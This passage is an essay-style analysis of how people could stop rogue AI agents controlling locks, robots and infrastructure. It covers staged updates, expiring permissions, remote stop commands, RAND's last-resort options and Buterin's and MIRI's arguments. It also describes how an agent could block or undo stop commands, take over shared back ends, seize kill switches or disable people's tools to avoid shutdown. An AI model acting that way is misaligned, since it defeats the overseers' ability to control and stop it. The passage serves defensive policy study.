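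The final step is mostly conjecture. There is no known case of an agent disabling people's phones or doors to avoid being stopped. To do so deliberately, it would have to work out which tools people were going to use and disable them first. An agent could also disable them by accident, without any planning, but this would have to happen during the emergency. That is most likely if the same mistake causes the emergency and disables the tools, as when an agent that manages a building's network breaks the network and the doors together.

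People might also not know who or what they were trying to stop. *Infinite Potential*, by the American policy research organisation RAND, describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Finding out who was behind the attack was a key need in the exercise.

### A million locks and one update

Suppose a million locks each have a 0.001 chance of failing this year, for unrelated reasons such as worn motors. On average, 1,000 will fail. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is:

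√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

More than 1,200 failures would be extraordinarily unlikely, so a repair company can plan for 1,000 and keep a few spares.

Now suppose that the locks never wear out, but all receive one update that has a 0.001 chance of disabling every one of them. The average is still 1,000 failures, but the standard deviation is:

1,000,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 31,600

With an update, either all the locks fail or none do. If locksmiths can replace 1,000 locks a day, replacing those with worn motors takes about a day, while replacing all one million after a bad update takes 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

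People can learn little about this risk from a maker's good record. A maker that has sent out 50 such updates has a 95% chance of never having had a disaster, and its customers would reasonably call the locks reliable.

The maker could divide the locks into groups that run separately written software, so that a fault in one group's update is not evidence of a fault in the others.

| Groups | Locks in each group | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one group fails |
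|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 32 | Almost 100% |

More groups mean more frequent but smaller failures. No maker would write 1,000 versions of its software, and even ten would be expensive to maintain. Releasing one version in ten stages is cheaper and gives much the same protection if someone notices a failure before the next stage.

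These figures describe accidents. An agent trying to disable the locks would look for something they share, and if ten groups of locks share a back end, an agent inside it could attack all ten through it. Even ten separate back ends might not slow an agent down much, because ten copies of it could attack them at the same time. Taking over a practice company network typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so taking over ten similar networks would cost about $1,700.

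### One command to stop every robot

The connection that lets one update disable a million locks also lets one command stop a fleet of robots. Suppose an agent is misdirecting 10,000 delivery robots. If 50 workers can each find and switch off six robots an hour, stopping them all will take about 33 hours. A remote command could do it in a minute.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists disabling or recalling autonomous robots among the measures for a serious loss of control, along with shutting down groups of computers and cutting network connections. Gruetzemacher warns that these measures work only if the authorities can reach whatever the AI depends on, which they may not be able to do if it has spread to consumer devices.

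Remote updates also fix security flaws that an agent could otherwise use. In October 2016, attackers used millions of webcams, video recorders and other devices to overwhelm Dyn, a company that many websites relied on, and knocked Twitter and Reddit offline. Schneier wrote that the attack code became public and that a dozen attack tools were using it within a week. Owners couldn't update the vulnerable video recorders and could only throw them away. A maker that can send a fix overnight has a good chance of protecting its devices before attackers exploit them, while one that relies on owners to install the fix, as with the KARR anti-theft devices, will probably be too late.

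AI could help attackers exploit a flaw before every device is fixed, because comparing a fix with the old software shows where the flaw was. If a maker spreads a fix evenly over seven days and an agent works out the flaw after one day, six devices in seven are still vulnerable. This is a reason to shorten the stages for security fixes, even at a higher risk of sending out a faulty one.

### Permissions that run out

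A stop command has to reach the robot, and an agent might block it. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should instead need periodic cryptographic permission from infrastructure that people control, with hardware or firmware enforcing the rule. People would stop the robots by withholding the next permission.

The difficulty is deciding how long each permission should last. The table compares how quickly people could stop the robots with what would happen in a 15-hour server failure, about as long as the AWS outage of October 2025. It assumes that the robots' renewal times are spread evenly.

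| Each permission lasts | Longest wait for a robot to stop | Average wait | Robots that stop during the server failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | All |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 63% |
| 1 week | 7 days | 3.5 days | 9% |

Stopping after an hour without contact may be reasonable for warehouse robots, since an unnecessary stop costs money but rarely hurts anyone. It would be a bad choice for cars, as Porsche owners in Russia found when their alarm modules lost contact.

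In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed that industrial AI hardware should need new permission every week to keep running. A chip in each machine would check that three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, had all signed that week's permission. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could exempt a favoured user. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

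With this rule, any one of the three bodies can stop everything, even by mistake. If each fails to sign one week in 1,000, the world's industrial AI hardware will stop by accident about once every six years. If two signatures were enough, and the failures were unrelated, an accidental stop would happen about once every 6,400 years. But stopping a dangerous AI would then take two bodies, and an agent that obtained two signing keys could keep the machines running.

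Buterin calls the plan a stopgap, because work that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The plan deliberately excludes consumer laptops, so it would not cover an agent like OpenClaw running on a home computer.

### When people and an agent can both send commands

A remote stop helps people only if the agent can't undo it. If people and the agent can both send a robot ordinary commands, it obeys whichever arrives last, and the agent can keep sending them without tiring. If both can also install firmware, the first to do so may be able to make the robot reject everyone else's commands.

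Under a rule like the one for emergency stops in factories, people could stop a robot from anywhere but would have to restart it by hand at the robot itself. An AI agent with the same remote access could then stop robots but not restart them. Gruetzemacher similarly proposes that power stations have a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass through a network, and a restart that requires two people to prove their identity in person. Gruetzemacher also wants an automatic safety cut-off to disconnect the system by default if the cut-off is compromised.

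A remote stop works well for machines that are safe when they stop. It is dangerous for an ambulance or a phone network, because an AI agent could use it against the people trying to deal with the agent. The van that takes an engineer to a data centre should therefore have no remote disable. This is easy to arrange with an old van, but a company that owns only self-driving vans would have to choose between being able to stop them remotely and being sure they will start.

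Cutting a device's connection stops both people and an AI agent from controlling it remotely, at least until the agent finds another route. A household can do this by unplugging its router, but for an agent that has spread around the world, someone would have to cut off a large part of the internet. Schneier recommended that connected devices keep some basic functions when offline, which would make disconnecting them much less disruptive.

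### RAND's last resorts

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether that could be done and assesses two other responses to an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened people on a catastrophic scale. It covers only options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

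The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where each creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. Covering an area the size of the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the walls of a data centre might protect its computers, while the power lines that people depend on would probably be damaged. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack. Vermeer considers the option very unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

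Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it might hinder people more than the AI. The domain name system (DNS) relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which are based in the United States. If all 13 went down, stored copies of their records would keep most names working for about a day. After that, a capable AI could still reach servers by their numerical addresses. Facebook's engineers lost access to many of their tools when the company's DNS failed in 2021, and people responding to a rogue AI would presumably lose theirs too.

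Vermeer also considered making the large networks that carry most internet traffic withdraw their routes, but this would require control of many companies outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder, since it has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, existing or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the AI would survive wherever it was already running, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. Makers also could not send stop commands or repairs to their devices, although robots with expiring permissions would stop by themselves.

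The remaining option is to release other AI programs. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another kind would find the rogue AI and delete it, but it might need as much freedom as the rogue AI, which could make it hard to control. Building a kill switch into the vermin would let people remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first, as it might with any mechanism for disabling something remotely.

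Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that planning with other countries and preventing such a crisis matter more. The assessment of the three options is persuasive, but it doesn't show that people can't stop an AI, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures. Cutting power to a data centre, for example, would be the obvious response to an agent in a known place.

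Other RAND work offers more hope of protecting infrastructure beforehand. According to a RAND paper discussed in the forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, practical safeguards should be possible even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Gruetzemacher, who builds on this approach, explains that the safeguards would rely on physical and mathematical limits that no AI can get around. An AI would then have to try something less certain to work, such as persuading a person to help it.

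### Whether people would switch off the power

People who can switch an AI off may not agree to do it. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that they probably won't. According to the essay, people will willingly give AI control of important systems because it works. If an AI's trading advice is good, an investment firm that checks every recommendation will earn less than one that follows the advice blindly. And once a hospital saves 200 lives a week with AI instead of 100, switching the AI off would mean 100 more deaths a week.

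The essay calls "We can just shut it down" a "fabricated option" because anyone proposing to cut power on purpose would face strong opposition, especially if experts disagreed about the threat. Its main historical example is from 1931, when the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison after his death. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary dimming of lights for one minute. To show the damage a power cut can do, the essay cites the 2003 blackout, which affected some 50 million people for 29 hours and may have killed as many as 90. It also cites the 2021 Texas power failures, which it says killed about 700 people (the state's official count was 246).

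Edison's death is weak evidence of what would happen in an emergency because nobody thought the electricity was dangerous, as the essay partly acknowledges. Governments and companies switch things off when they see a reason to and control the switch. Iraq has repeatedly cut off its internet for hours to stop pupils cheating in exams, and Baidu suspended its robotaxis in Wuhan for four months after one evening's failure. The essay is more convincing about shutdowns that require several rival countries to agree quickly about a disputed threat.

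Remote control can also make a shutdown less harmful. Edison's mourners could only turn everything off or leave it on, whereas an operator with a back end can stop one fleet of robots and keep hospitals running. It is easier to get agreement for a shutdown that does less harm. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if the country has prepared its food supplies, medicines and backup power. But if a system can switch off selected customers, an agent could also use it to choose who loses power.

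### Buterin's case for hardware that people can check

That danger is part of why Buterin prefers to make ordinary systems harder to attack. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

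Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders eventually. An AI that finds software flaws is dangerous if only attackers have it, but if everyone has it, developers can fix the flaws before release. Hardware would also have to improve, and Buterin wants critical components to be made in ways that let people verify the result. One project, IRIS, inspects finished chips with infrared light. Buterin also wants police and other physical security to be under local control, because a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack. Local forces could use open-source technology, whose design anyone may examine. Buterin would therefore rather protect potential victims than hunt down every attacker.

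Buterin suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, to encourage them to pay for better security. A large solar company could insure itself against this liability. The rule would be harsh on someone who bought one badly made lock, unless it applied only to large operators or let the owner recover the money from the maker.

If a lock's design were open, an independent laboratory could build the firmware from the published code and check that it matched the file the maker had signed. Such a check would have helped in the dispute over why Deye's inverters stopped. But an owner who can inspect an update may still be unable to refuse it. A popular open design could also lead to common-cause failures, because one overlooked flaw would affect every maker that used it.

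Several critics replied under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that in the scenario the defensive technology would come from AI. If the best AIs all worked together against people, they could supply poor defences or none. Kokotajlo agreed with much of Buterin's essay but thought that some threats have to be hunted down, just as societies catch murderers instead of giving everyone body armour. Kokotajlo also feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose.

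Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought six months might not matter much, because building physical infrastructure takes years even for an attacker. He also suggested asking human experts for their own list of promising defences. If an AI kept missing ideas the experts had found, people would have reason to distrust it. Kokotajlo doubted that a company's staff would ever agree that the evidence was strong enough.

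Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that people rarely build defences before they need them, and asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. The history of everyday devices supports this objection. Eight Sleep gave its beds an outage mode only after an outage, and Enercon prepared backup links only after losing contact with its turbines.

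Demski's objection is harder to test, and it applies only if the most capable AIs are hostile and cooperating with each other. It also doesn't apply to equipment made without AI, including most of the mechanical breakers and metal keys now in use. New verifiable hardware would take time to replace what people already have. If locks last ten years and owners replace them at a steady rate, half of those in use five years from now will still be today's models.
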